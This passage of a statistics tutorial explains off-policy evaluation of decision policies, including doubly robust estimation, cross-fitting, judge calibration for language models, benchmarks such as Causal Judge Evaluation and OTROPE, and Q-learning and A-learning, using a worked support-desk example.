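| 0.5 for everyone | 2.5 (correct) | 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.4 × (0.81 − 0.5) | 0.81 |
| Correct | 4 | 0.81 + 4 × 0.4 × 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 4 | 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 × (0.81 − 0.5) | 0.996 |

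In the second row, the correct model's errors average zero at both decisions, so their weights don't matter. The estimate is nearly a perfect score when both models are wrong.

### Why the errors multiply

The 0.996 follows from a general formula for the bias. Let r₂ be the true propensity of the policy's second action divided by the analyst's estimate of it. Among tickets with the same history, the correction in G₂ removes the outcome model's error r₂ times over. On average, then,

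G₂ = Q̂₂ + r₂(Q₂ − Q̂₂) = Q₂ + (1 − r₂)(Q̂₂ − Q₂)

where Q₂ is the true expected outcome and Q̂₂ the model's prediction, both for the policy's action. If r₂ = 1, the correction removes the error exactly. If Q̂₂ = Q₂, there is no error to remove. Repeating the argument at the first decision gives the total bias:

bias = E[(1 − r₁)(Q̂₁ − Q₁)] + E[r₁(1 − r₂)(Q̂₂ − Q₂)]

The second average is over the histories that arise after the policy's first action.

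Each term in the bias is the product of a propensity error and an outcome error. In the example, the first propensity is correct, so r₁ = 1 and the first term is zero. The analyst put the second propensity at 0.5 when it was 0.8, so r₂ = 1.6. The outcome model's predictions are too low by 0.31 on average, so the bias is (1 − 1.6) × (−0.31) = 0.186. Halving both errors would reduce the bias to a quarter, about 0.05.

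The formula also shows that only one of the two models needs to be correct at each decision, and it can be a different one each time. Correct first-stage propensities and a correct second-stage outcome model are enough for a consistent estimate, even if the other two models are wrong. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) proves a version of this for any fixed number of steps, using the accumulated weight up to each step instead of the separate propensities.

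Errors matter more in long sequences because the factor r₁ multiplies the later error. With ten decisions and a ratio of 1.6 at each, the nine earlier ratios would multiply the last product in the bias by 1.6⁹, or about 69.

### When both models are somewhat wrong

Real models are almost always somewhat wrong, so it matters how the estimators perform when they are. In *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, Bang and Robins (2005) simulated studies with 500 participants, 70% of whom dropped out before the final measurement. Dropout is mathematically similar to departing from a policy, and the propensity here is the probability of staying. The true average outcome was 11, and the estimators had these average errors over 1,000 simulations.

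| Correct models | Weighting | Outcome models | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Propensities only | 0.02 | −4.82 | −0.20 |
| Outcomes only | −3.31 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Neither | −3.31 | −4.82 | −2.24 |

When both models were correct, the doubly robust estimator was also almost as precise as the outcome models alone. Its variance was 1.74, compared with 1.73 for the outcome models and 10.31 for weighting. Bang and Robins recommend it for routine use because it gives the analyst two chances of being nearly right.

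The last row of the table does not always hold. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) simulated a single-stage problem in which half the outcomes were missing and both models were wrong in ways an analyst would be unlikely to notice. In one sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance and the standard checks showed no problem. The true average was 210. With samples of 1,000, the typical (root mean squared) error was 1.72 for the regression alone, 12.10 for self-normalized weighting and 157.21 for the standard doubly robust estimator.

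A few enormous weights caused much of the doubly robust estimator's error, but not all of it. Its median absolute error was 5.32, compared with 1.15 for the regression. Its typical error had been only 12.96 with samples of 200, so the larger sample made it less accurate. Self-normalizing the weights in the correction helped, but none of the doubly robust methods that Kang and Schafer tried improved on the plain regression.

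In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2008), who had developed the method, largely accept the diagnosis. They reply that the weights in this example vary enormously, a danger they had been warning about since the 1990s, and agree that a parametric outcome model may be preferable in such cases. For a support desk, the argument for using both models is therefore strong when the weights are moderate but weak when a few tickets carry most of the weight.

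### Fitting and correcting on different tickets

The correction works only if the outcome model's errors on the log resemble its errors elsewhere. A flexible model can fail this condition by memorizing the log. If it reproduces every ticket's satisfaction exactly, its errors on the log are all zero, so the correction is also zero and the estimate depends only on the model's predictions.

*Cross-fitting* solves this problem by never applying a model to the tickets that trained it. Kallus and Uehara's version has three steps.

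1. Divide the log at random into K parts, with K at least 2.
2. For each part, fit the propensity and outcome models on all the other parts.
3. Calculate G₁ for every ticket with the models that did not use it, and average the results.

Every ticket still counts in the final average, so this is more efficient than setting aside half of the log for fitting. The split must keep each ticket whole. If the same customers return often, it is safer to keep all of a customer's tickets in one part, since a model could otherwise recognize the customer. Jiang and Li add that the target policy must not depend on the tickets used to evaluate it.

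With cross-fitting, the models can be flexible and fairly slow to learn. The sampling error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tickets. The bias from the two models is negligible if the product of their errors shrinks faster than that:

(propensity error) × (outcome error) = o(n^(−1/2))

Errors that shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4) are enough, as long as both models converge to the truth. For a log of 10,000 tickets, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so two models with errors of roughly 0.1 can be good enough for an estimate that is accurate to about 0.01. With an outcome model alone, the estimate could be off by the model's full error. One model's error can also shrink more slowly if the other's shrinks faster.

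The condition is much weaker when the log contains the exact probabilities with which a model sampled its actions. The outcome model then has to converge to the truth, but it can do so at any speed. If it doesn't converge to the truth, the estimate is still consistent but less precise. This is a good reason for developers to store action probabilities when they log an agent's decisions.

### From survey statistics to reinforcement learning

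Survey statisticians found the one-stage formula first. Kang and Schafer trace it to 1976 work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman on estimating population averages from surveys whose designers chose each person's probability of being sampled. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version in 1994 for regression with missing data, and Robins and Rotnitzky continued this work in 1995. Bang and Robins credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing in 1999 that the estimator stays consistent if either model is correct.

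Bang and Robins made the method easier to use with several decisions. They add one predictor to each backward regression, the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatments received so far. Fitting the regression forces the weighted errors to sum to zero, so the predictions already include the correction. An analyst can do this with standard regression software.

Murphy, van der Laan and Robins developed a doubly robust estimator for dynamic treatment regimes in 2001. Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the idea about a decade later through single-decision problems, such as choosing which advertisement to show. Jiang and Li then extended that version to sequences of decisions. They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which the logging policy chose randomly among three actions for up to 100 steps. The doubly robust estimator was more accurate than weighting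 for all four target policies. A version that replaced the outcome model with a constant guess was also more accurate than weighting most of the time. In a sailing simulation, the doubly robust estimator had a smaller advantage, and self-normalized weighting did equally well for two of the four policies.

Thomas and Brunskill replaced the weights in Jiang and Li's formula with self-normalized ones, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. They also proposed an estimator called MAGIC, which *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as a weighted average of different blends of an outcome-model estimate and a doubly robust one. MAGIC uses the blend with the lowest estimated mean squared error. It performed best overall in Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, often with errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods.

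Kallus and Uehara worked out how precise any such estimator can be. For the two-stage problem, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach in a large log is

(1/n) { Var[Q₁(H₁, d₁)] + E[w₁² Var(Q₂(H₂, d₂) | H₁, A₁)] + E[w₁²w₂² Var(Y | H₂, A₂)] }

The three terms come from differences between tickets at the start, what staff learn after the first action, and the final outcome. Cross-fitted doubly robust estimation reaches this limit under the rate condition. Knowing the true propensities makes the limit easier to reach but doesn't lower it.

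The weights in the formula are products over all the decisions so far, so the limit generally grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. No estimator can avoid this without further assumptions. Kallus and Uehara make the Markov assumption and replace these products with state ratios, so the limit grows only polynomially. The Markov version is more precise, but it loses the guarantee that known propensities provide, because the analyst still has to estimate the ratios.

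Statisticians use the same estimators to search for good policies. Wang and Tom simulated 1,000 HIV patients and looked for the CD4 count below which treatment helps at the second decision. The true threshold was 360. Weighting gave an average threshold of 390 with a standard deviation of 62, and the doubly robust version gave 362 with a standard deviation of 20, even though its outcome model was wrong. An exact search is slow because Q̂₁ depends on how later decisions will be made, so it has to be refitted for each candidate policy. Wang and Tom instead used one set of outcome models that assumes the best later decisions.

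### What double robustness does not cover

"Either model is correct" means correct about the recorded history. In the earlier case, the software never stored whether a problem persisted. Of the 500 diagnosed tickets, 190 were escalated, and their average satisfaction was 0.71, but always escalating would give an average of 0.81.

An outcome model that predicts 0.71 fits the log perfectly. So does a propensity of 0.38, which gives each matching ticket a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.38) = 5.26. Weighting and the outcome model both give 0.71, and so does the doubly robust estimate, because the outcome model's errors average zero. Cross-fitting or a better algorithm would not bring the doubly robust estimate closer to 0.81.

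Comparing the estimators would not reveal the problem either, because the doubly robust, weighted and outcome-model estimates agree exactly when persistence is unlogged. Bang and Robins suggest this comparison as a check on the models. A large gap between the doubly robust and weighted estimates suggests that the propensities are wrong, and a large gap between the doubly robust and outcome-model estimates suggests that the outcome model is wrong. They consider a gap large if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard deviation over resampled versions of the data. The check is useful for finding bad models, though it can miss two that err in the same direction.

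### Confidence intervals

The simplest standard error for the doubly robust estimator is the standard deviation of G₁ across tickets, divided by √n. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. The table gives the large-sample values for "full diagnosis, then escalate only if it persists", assuming that the propensities are correct and that each satisfaction score is either 0 or 1.

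| Estimator | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.037 | 0.74 to 0.88 |
| Self-normalized weighting | 0.020 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 0.5 for everyone | 0.023 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | 0.019 | 0.77 to 0.85 |

The last row is at Kallus and Uehara's limit. Self-normalized weighting does almost as well here because all the matching tickets have the same weight.

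To compare two policies, the analyst should subtract their G₁ values ticket by ticket and calculate the standard error of the differences. This accounts for any tickets that match both policies. The estimated value of starting with a diagnosis is 0.09 higher than that of starting with a quick fix, with a standard error of 0.029 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.15. The log therefore supports diagnosing first, provided the assumptions hold.

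A bootstrap is often more convenient when the analyst has estimated the propensities or used self-normalized weights. The analyst draws tickets at random with replacement, refits every model, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. If customers appear more than once, the analyst should draw customers instead of tickets.

These intervals are approximations, and they can be much too narrow when a few weights dominate. Jiang and Li give a stricter alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size if the propensities are known. For an estimate whose individual terms span a range b, the error is at most

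b √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Plain weighting has terms between 0 and 2.5 here, so the 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.92. Jiang and Li find such intervals too pessimistic for most practical purposes and use the normal approximation in their own experiments.

The choice of estimator depends mainly on how the log arose and how uneven the weights are.

| Situation | Estimator | Interval |
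|---|---|---|
| Log stores the true action probabilities, and weights are moderate | Doubly robust with those probabilities and a cross-fitted outcome model | Standard error of G₁; Hoeffding if a guarantee is essential |
| True probabilities, but no usable outcome model | Self-normalized weighting, per decision if outcomes arrive along the way | Bootstrap over whole tickets |
| Human decisions with estimated propensities, and weights are moderate | Cross-fitted doubly robust, checked against the other two estimates | Bootstrap over customers, refitting all models |
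| A few tickets have most of the weight | Outcome model or a blend such as MAGIC, or a policy closer to the log | Bootstrap, which won't show errors in the outcome model |
| Long sequences whose current state captures the relevant past | Doubly robust with state ratios | Standard error from whole sequences |
| People acted on unrecorded information | None of these alone; add bounds from a sensitivity analysis | Bounds, widened for sampling error |

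## Evaluating language models and agents from logs

The support staff chose between two actions at a time, so every row of their log contained plenty of tickets. A language model that answers customers chooses a whole reply and will almost never write the same one twice. The earlier estimators still apply in principle, but importance weights become nearly useless. New replies also become very easy to generate.

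### When the action is a whole text

Because a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, its importance weight has one factor per token:

w = Π π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far)

where π₀ is the old model and π is the new one. Suppose the log of this ratio averages −0.03 on the old model's replies, which means the new model typically gives each token about 3% less probability. A reply of 200 tokens then has a typical weight of e⁻⁶, or 0.0025. If the log weights are roughly normal, the effective sample size is a fraction e⁻¹² of the log, so a million replies would be worth about six.

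The weights are also hard to calculate. A company can store the old model's probabilities as it logs each reply. To get the new model's probabilities, an analyst has to feed the old reply through the new model and read off each token's probability (*teacher forcing*). *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for their chat models, and that only one company was found that hosted open models and supported it reliably.

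Anyone can run a new language model on old prompts for very little money, whereas off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that nobody can run the target policy. Judging the replies is expensive because it takes expert reviewers or real customers. Evaluation then becomes a missing-data problem in which all the replies are available but most lack quality labels.

Generating new replies to logged tickets only helps if somebody can assess a reply on its own. A support desk can generate a new first reply to a ticket from last March, but it can't find out whether that reply would have solved the customer's problem.

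### Surrogate outcomes and judge calibration

A *surrogate outcome* is an early or easily obtained measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. For language models, the usual surrogate is a score from another model, called a judge. Judge models tend to give higher scores to long, elaborate replies, so a developer who chooses the highest-scoring model may just be choosing the wordiest one.

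Suppose a judge gives the desk's old agent an average score of 0.80 and a new agent 0.85, while experts would give the old agent 0.70 and the new one 0.60. The judge scores both agents too high, but its error is larger for long replies, and the new agent writes more of them.

| Type of reply | Judge's score minus experts' | Share of old agent's replies | Share of new agent's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
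| Short | 0.05 | 80% | 20% |
| Long | 0.30 | 20% | 80% |
| Average error | | 0.10 | 0.25 |

*Calibration* means learning a function f(S, X) that predicts the expert's score from the judge's score S and other features X, such as length. The analyst fits f on a small labeled sample and applies it to the rest of the data. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the same idea in economics in 2019 as the "surrogate index", which estimates long-term effects from short-term measurements. Landesberg and Narayan fit a smooth function of the judge's score and the reply's length, then apply isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases while keeping the labeled sample's average unchanged. This would be enough in the support example, because the judge's error depends only on length.

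### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested these methods on 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four policies were a copy that differed only in its random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. All five answered every prompt. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores at about 16 times the price. The benchmark therefore treats GPT-5's assessment of a policy as its true quality, which may differ from users' own assessment.

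The experiment compared 13 estimators on 500 to 5,000 prompts, with reference scores for 5% to 100% of the prompts, and repeated each combination 50 times. The *direct method* generates fresh replies from the new model and averages their calibrated scores, without weights.

| Estimator | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalized weighting | 38.3% |
| Stabilized weighting | 47.1% |
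| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, calibrated with length | 94.1% |
| Fresh replies, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% |
| Direct method, calibrated with length | 94.4% |

Guessing would get 50%. The doubly robust estimator's weighted correction only added noise to the estimates from its outcome model. Landesberg and Narayan had expected this estimator to perform best because it uses both the log and the fresh replies.

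They were also surprised by the stabilized weights. For the modified prompt, the raw weights had an effective sample size of 0.6% of the log. Stabilization raised this to 95.4%, but the rankings were still no better than guessing. Stabilization replaces each weight with one that depends only on the judge's score, then blends several versions to reduce variance. An effective sample size of 95.4% means that the weights are almost equal, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 around their average of 1. The estimate for any new model is therefore close to the unweighted average score of the old model's replies. This would also explain why stabilized weighting had a small typical error of 0.025 when the unhelpful policy was left out. The remaining models have similar true scores, so the old model's average is nearly right for all of them but does little to identify the best one.

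Calibration improved the rankings only slightly but improved the confidence intervals a lot. With raw judge scores, the 95% intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. With calibrated scores, they contained it 15% to 52% of the time if the analyst treated f as known exactly. Refitting f in every bootstrap sample and correcting for its average error on the labeled replies raised coverage to about 95%. In the cheapest setting, with 5,000 prompts and reference scores for 5% of them, the direct method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring everything with GPT-5.

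### A floor on the precision of weighting

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of weighting with a lower bound on its standard error. Let T be a set of replies that are typical of the new model. The new model writes a reply in T with probability α, and the old model does so with probability β. Weighting has to raise the share of T from β to α, so the weights in T average α/β. Their squares, averaged over the whole log, then come to at least β × (α/β)² = α²/β. If the outcome for any given reply in T still varies with a standard deviation of at least σ, then

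standard error ≥ (σ/√n) · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²)

where χ² measures how unequal the weights are within T.

The matching diagnostic is *target-typicality coverage*. The analyst calculates how improbable each reply's tokens are, on average, under the new model, and finds the cutoff that 90% of the new model's own replies meet. T is the set of replies that meet this cutoff, so α is 0.9 and β is the share of logged replies in T. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log if this coverage is below 70%.

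| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilized | Coverage | Inflation of standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

Only the identical copy passes, and even its numbers fall short of the 100% raw effective sample size and 90% coverage that a true copy should have. The shortfall probably comes from errors in teacher forcing, such as rounding and differences in how the software splits text into tokens. Landesberg and Narayan can't separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage. In their simulation with exact probabilities, coverage under medium and large policy changes fell from over 80% for 25-token replies to under 1% for 400-token replies. Weighting's error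 grew 20- to 50-fold, so poor coverage can ruin weighting even without teacher-forcing errors.

The diagnostic is less informative than the bound. Coverage of 49.4% by itself multiplies the standard error by only 0.9/√0.494, or about 1.3, and coverage of 19% by about 2.1. Most of the inflation in the table must therefore come from unequal weights within T, which coverage doesn't measure. Of the three failing policies, the modified prompt has the highest coverage but also the largest inflation. No policy had coverage between 49% and 80%, so the benchmark can't show whether 70% is the right threshold. The proof applies only to the true weights. Stabilized weights can have a variance below the bound, but they introduce bias.

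### Checking the calibration on a new model

A calibration learned from the old model's replies may be wrong for the new model's. The resulting error in the policy value is exactly the average residual,

E[Y − f(S, X)]

taken over the new model's replies, where Y is the reference score. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 reference scores for each new model and testing whether this average differs from zero. They call this a transport test, because it checks whether the calibration carries over. The copy, the modified prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge had overestimated it by almost a third of the scale. In a separate experiment on writing code, GPT-4o mini also failed the test when it judged its own output.

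A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02. At the significance level used in the benchmark (1.25% for each of four policies), the test would miss a bias of 0.05 about half the time, and many models differ by less than that. Errors can also cancel, for example if the judge's scores are too high for billing questions and too low for technical ones.

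A change in how often replies are good can break the calibration too, because a reply with a middling score is more likely to be good when most replies are good. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on pairs of replies where people had preferred the first one about half the time. When they calibrated on samples where that share was 30% or 70%, the estimates were off by 0.14. An older correction, which uses the judge's error rates for each type of case, stayed within 0.007 on average. When the share in the samples matched, the older correction was less accurate, with a typical error of 0.032 compared to 0.009 for calibration.

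### Prediction-powered inference

Labels for the new model's replies can also correct the estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by adding the judge's average error on the labeled replies to its average score on all the replies:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ ĝ(unlabeled replies) + (1/n) Σ [g − ĝ](labeled replies)

Here g is the expert's score, ĝ is the judge's, and there are N unlabeled and n labeled replies. This estimator is closely related to the doubly robust estimator for one decision, but the propensity is now the probability that a reply receives a label. If the company picks replies for labeling at random, it knows that probability exactly, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

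The guarantee no longer holds when the labeled replies come from another model. This is common, since a company may have plenty of expert labels for its old agent and none yet for the new one. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the bias is then the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models. In the support example, the formula takes the new agent's judge score of 0.85 and subtracts the error of 0.10 measured on the old agent. The resulting estimate of 0.75 makes the new agent look better than the old one, which scores 0.70, but the new agent's true value is 0.60. In missing-data terms, this violates positivity, because the new agent's replies had no chance of being labeled.

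The doubly robust remedy is to multiply each labeled residual by π/π₀, but that ratio is again a product over tokens. In a typical sample, nearly all the weights would be close to zero, so the correction would be too, and the estimate would stay near the judge's uncorrected 0.85.

### Reweighting by meaning

OTROPE avoids token probabilities by comparing replies in an *embedding space*, where a model represents each text as a list of numbers and texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. It gives each labeled reply from the old model a weight, chosen so that the weighted collection lies as close as possible to the new model's replies. The measure of closeness is optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one collection onto the other. Without the smoothing that Xiang and colleagues add to speed up the calculation, the solution is simple. Each new reply passes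 its share of the weight to the nearest labeled reply. The estimate is then

V̂ = (1/N) Σ ĝ(new replies) + Σ wᵢ [g − ĝ](labeled reply i)

with weights that sum to 1. In the support example, the new agent's long replies would be nearest to the old agent's long replies. These would receive 80% of the weight instead of 20%, so the correction would be −0.25 and the estimate 0.60.

Two assumptions replace overlap between token sequences. Every kind of new reply must have labeled replies nearby, and the judge's error must change smoothly from one reply to its neighbors. The second assumption would fail if the new agent's replies contained invented refund policies that the judge didn't detect, but otherwise read just like the old agent's correct replies.

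Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's replies to those from a pool of other models. Their judge was a weighted combination of small models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions. The first two columns use data from Chatbot Arena and the last two use RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences.

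| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude and human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |

OTROPE has the smallest error in every column, but its lead is uncertain on RewardBench 2, where its error had a standard deviation of 0.077 for Claude and 0.046 for the mixture. The first two methods were also at a disadvantage because they had to use approximate weights from a classifier. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embedding with counts of words and word pairs, OTROPE was still best or tied for best in three of four comparisons on Chatbot Arena, so the method may depend more on vocabulary and style than on meaning.

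The theory guarantees only a slow rate, because part of the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d₀), where d₀ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the replies vary. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labels. By comparison, having experts label 100 randomly chosen replies from the new model gives an average error of at most about 0.04 for a win-or-lose outcome, without any judge or embedding. A company that can afford 100 fresh labels should probably buy them, and use OTROPE when it can't.

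### Simulating the environment for multi-turn agents

OTROPE handles only single replies. For agents that act over many turns, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a *world model* to predict what the environment will return after each action. The new agent then acts in this simulated environment. This resembles the g-formula, except that a neural network replaces the observed frequencies P(l₂ | l₁, a₁).

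The world model represents each observation, such as a web page, as 64 numbers. A diffusion model generates all 64 numbers of the next observation together, starting from random noise and removing it in 50 steps. If a model instead wrote the page token by token, an early mistake could make the rest wrong. The agent receives the result as eight artificial tokens and chooses an action, and this repeats for up to 30 turns. Liu and colleagues train their own encoder for the observations because two texts that differ by a single "not" can be close together in a general-purpose embedding yet lead to very different results. This objection to general-purpose embeddings also applies to OTROPE.

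Liu and colleagues tested the method on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping, all in text. The ratio between the two agents' probabilities for a whole run varied by 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, far too much for weighting to handle. The method's estimates had a rank correlation with true performance of 0.67 to 0.90 in six comparisons, averaging 0.82. Self-normalized weighting came second at 0.48, a low score that they attribute partly to rounding of tiny weights.

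These were fairly easy rankings. Five of the six comparisons each ranked five versions of one agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. A method can rank these well by detecting that more randomness is worse. The sixth comparison pooled two agents, for ten versions in total, and had a correlation of 0.81. The results are also noisy because there were so few versions. For one household agent, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 depending on the random seed.

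The estimates were far too high. The shopping agent scored 0.073 in reality and 0.484 in the simulation. One household agent had a true success rate of 0.25 and an estimated rate of 0.79. When all its actions were random, it never succeeded, but the estimate was still 0.78. The published pseudocode appears to score each simulated run by its similarity to logged successes instead of its predicted reward, which would explain the gap. Such scores might help a developer choose which agents to test first, but they can't show whether an agent is good enough to deploy.

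Part of the theory is also doubtful. Converting the old agent's distribution of runs into the new agent's requires multiplying by the new agent's action probabilities and dividing by the old agent's. Liu and colleagues leave out the division because the old probabilities are usually unknown, and state that the result can still be exact. That is true only if the old agent chose evenly among its options. If the old agent takes an action 90% of the time and the new one 50%, the product without the division still gives 90%. The method also steers the simulation towards observations after which the new agent's later actions are likely, but a real web page does not depend on what its visitor will do next. Removing this steering cut the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30, so the steering helped there for reasons the theory does not explain.

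A world model needs a log that shows what follows the new agent's actions in situations like those the agent will reach. Token overlap isn't needed, because the logged actions can be worded differently from the new agent's as long as they have the same effect on the environment. Like any outcome model, a world model will return a plausible-looking next page even where the log has nothing comparable.

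### Logs that still suit weighting

Weighting works well when an analyst can group messages into a few actions, such as escalating a ticket or not. In the original support log, no weight exceeded 10. Landesberg and Narayan expect weighting to remain usable for choices among tools and for short outputs, although their benchmark included neither.

An analyst can estimate a model's propensity to call a tool without token probabilities, by running the model 200 times on the same logged input and counting the runs in which it calls the tool. Rare choices need more runs, because the model would call a tool with a 1% propensity in only about two of 200 runs, and small propensities produce the largest weights.

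The analyst also has to use the action that the software executed, which may differ from the one the model wrote. Liu and colleagues describe a household agent that tried to go to a garbage can when it was already there. The software replaced this invalid command with the first of the closest valid ones, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The next observation resulted from the cabinet command, so a weight based on the agent's own text would credit the wrong action.

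Weighting can also compare two models, but only if they are nearly identical. For replies of 200 tokens, an effective sample size of 30% requires the average log ratio to stay within about 0.003 per token, a tenth of the difference in the first example. In the benchmark, changing only the system prompt reduced the raw effective sample size to 0.6%, though errors in teacher forcing account for some of that drop. Weighting has the same problem with long agent runs, even when the agent chooses between only two tools at each step.

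## Learning a better policy from the log

So far, a manager has proposed a policy and the analyst has estimated its value. The analyst can also use the log to look for a better policy. The support log allows only eight policies, so the analyst can easily compare them all. But if the history at a single decision contains ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Statisticians narrow the search by modeling the outcome, the difference an action makes, or the policy itself.

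### Q-learning

Q-learning works backwards like fitted Q-evaluation, but without a target policy. It starts with the last decision, because the best action there doesn't depend on later decisions. For every ticket, it keeps the highest prediction among the possible second actions, then fits the first-stage model Q̂₁ to those predictions. The learned policy takes the action with the highest prediction at each decision.

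In the support log, the row averages can serve as the second-stage model Q̂₂. Its highest prediction is 0.6 for a persisting problem, if the desk escalates it, and 0.9 for a fixed problem, whether or not the desk escalates it. Averaging these highest predictions gives 0.72 after a quick fix and 0.81 after a full diagnosis, so the learned policy is to run a full diagnosis and escalate if the problem persists. The desk can leave fixed problems alone to save the specialists' time.

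Q-learning also gives a rule for histories that its own policy would avoid, such as a problem that persists after a quick fix. This is useful when an AI agent takes over a ticket that a person has already started. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) shows that the same rules are also best for "midstream" patients, who have already begun treatment, provided the records contain everything relevant that influenced the earlier treatment.

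Q-learning's weakness is that its outcome model has to be right at every decision. The linear regression that estimated a benefit of 0.135 from escalation on every ticket would lead Q-learning to escalate them all. Earlier decisions are harder to model than the last one. Suppose escalation changes the outcome by ψ₀ + ψ₁L₂. The predicted outcome under the better action then contains the term max(0, ψ₀ + ψ₁L₂), which has a kink where the effect changes sign. Averaging over L₂ turns this into a curved function of the earlier history, so a linear Q̂₁ is usually wrong even if a linear Q̂₂ is right. Flexible models can fit the curve, but their recommendations are harder to explain.

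### A-learning

*A-learning*, short for advantage learning, models only the difference between two actions:

C(h) = Q(h, 1) − Q(h, 0)

A customer's subscription plan may predict satisfaction very well, but it's irrelevant to the decision if escalation helps customers on every plan equally. The version of A-learning that Robins developed, *g-estimation*, looks for the function C that solves

Σ λ(H) · (A − π(H)) · (Y − A·C(H) − m(H)) = 0

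Here π is the propensity of action 1, m is a guess at the outcome under action 0, and λ is a function that supplies one equation per unknown parameter. Subtracting A·C(H) from the outcome removes the action's effect. If C is right, the remainder should be unrelated to the action staff chose, given the history.

Staff escalated 360 of the 450 persisting problems in the support log. Even with the terrible guess m = 0, the equation becomes

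360 × 0.2 × (0.6 − C) − 90 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0

and gives the correct answer, C = 0.3. For fixed problems the answer is 0. The guess doesn't matter because the propensities are right, and a correct m would protect against wrong propensities in the same way. However, C itself must have the right form. If the analyst assumes that escalation helps every ticket equally, the equation gives 0.135, just as the regression did.

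To move back to the first decision, A-learning keeps each ticket's recorded outcome and adds back the value lost through a poor second action. Staff failed to escalate 60 persisting problems after a quick fix and 30 after a diagnosis. Adding 0.3 to the outcome of each of those tickets raises the average from 0.684 to 0.72 for a quick fix and from 0.792 to 0.81 for a diagnosis.

Schulte and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with one decision and 200 patients. When every model was correct, A-learning's mean squared error was 6% larger than Q-learning's for one of the two coefficients that determine the policy, and 174% larger for the other. But the policies were almost equally good, achieving 95% and 97% of the best possible average outcome. When the outcome model was badly wrong, Q-learning's policy was about 10% worse than A-learning's. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic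 Treatment Regimes* (Barrett, Henderson and Rosthøj, 2013) found a similar trade-off between g-estimation and a regression method that is more precise when its models are right.

### Searching over policies

Policy search starts with a set of candidate policies, such as "treat when the CD4 count is below some threshold". The analyst estimates each candidate's value by weighting or with the doubly robust estimator, then picks the policy with the highest estimate. This is slow when a policy has many adjustable parameters, because the estimated value jumps whenever a small change in a threshold puts a patient on the other side of it.

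*Outcome weighted learning* avoids the jumps by turning the search into a classification problem. The analyst trains a classifier to predict staff's actions, but weights each ticket by its outcome divided by its propensity. For problems that persisted after a diagnosis, the 120 escalated tickets have a total weight of 120 × 0.6/0.8 = 90, and the other 30 have a total weight of 30 × 0.3/0.2 = 45. The classifier therefore learns to escalate, and would do so even if staff had rarely escalated, because the propensities correct for how common each action was.

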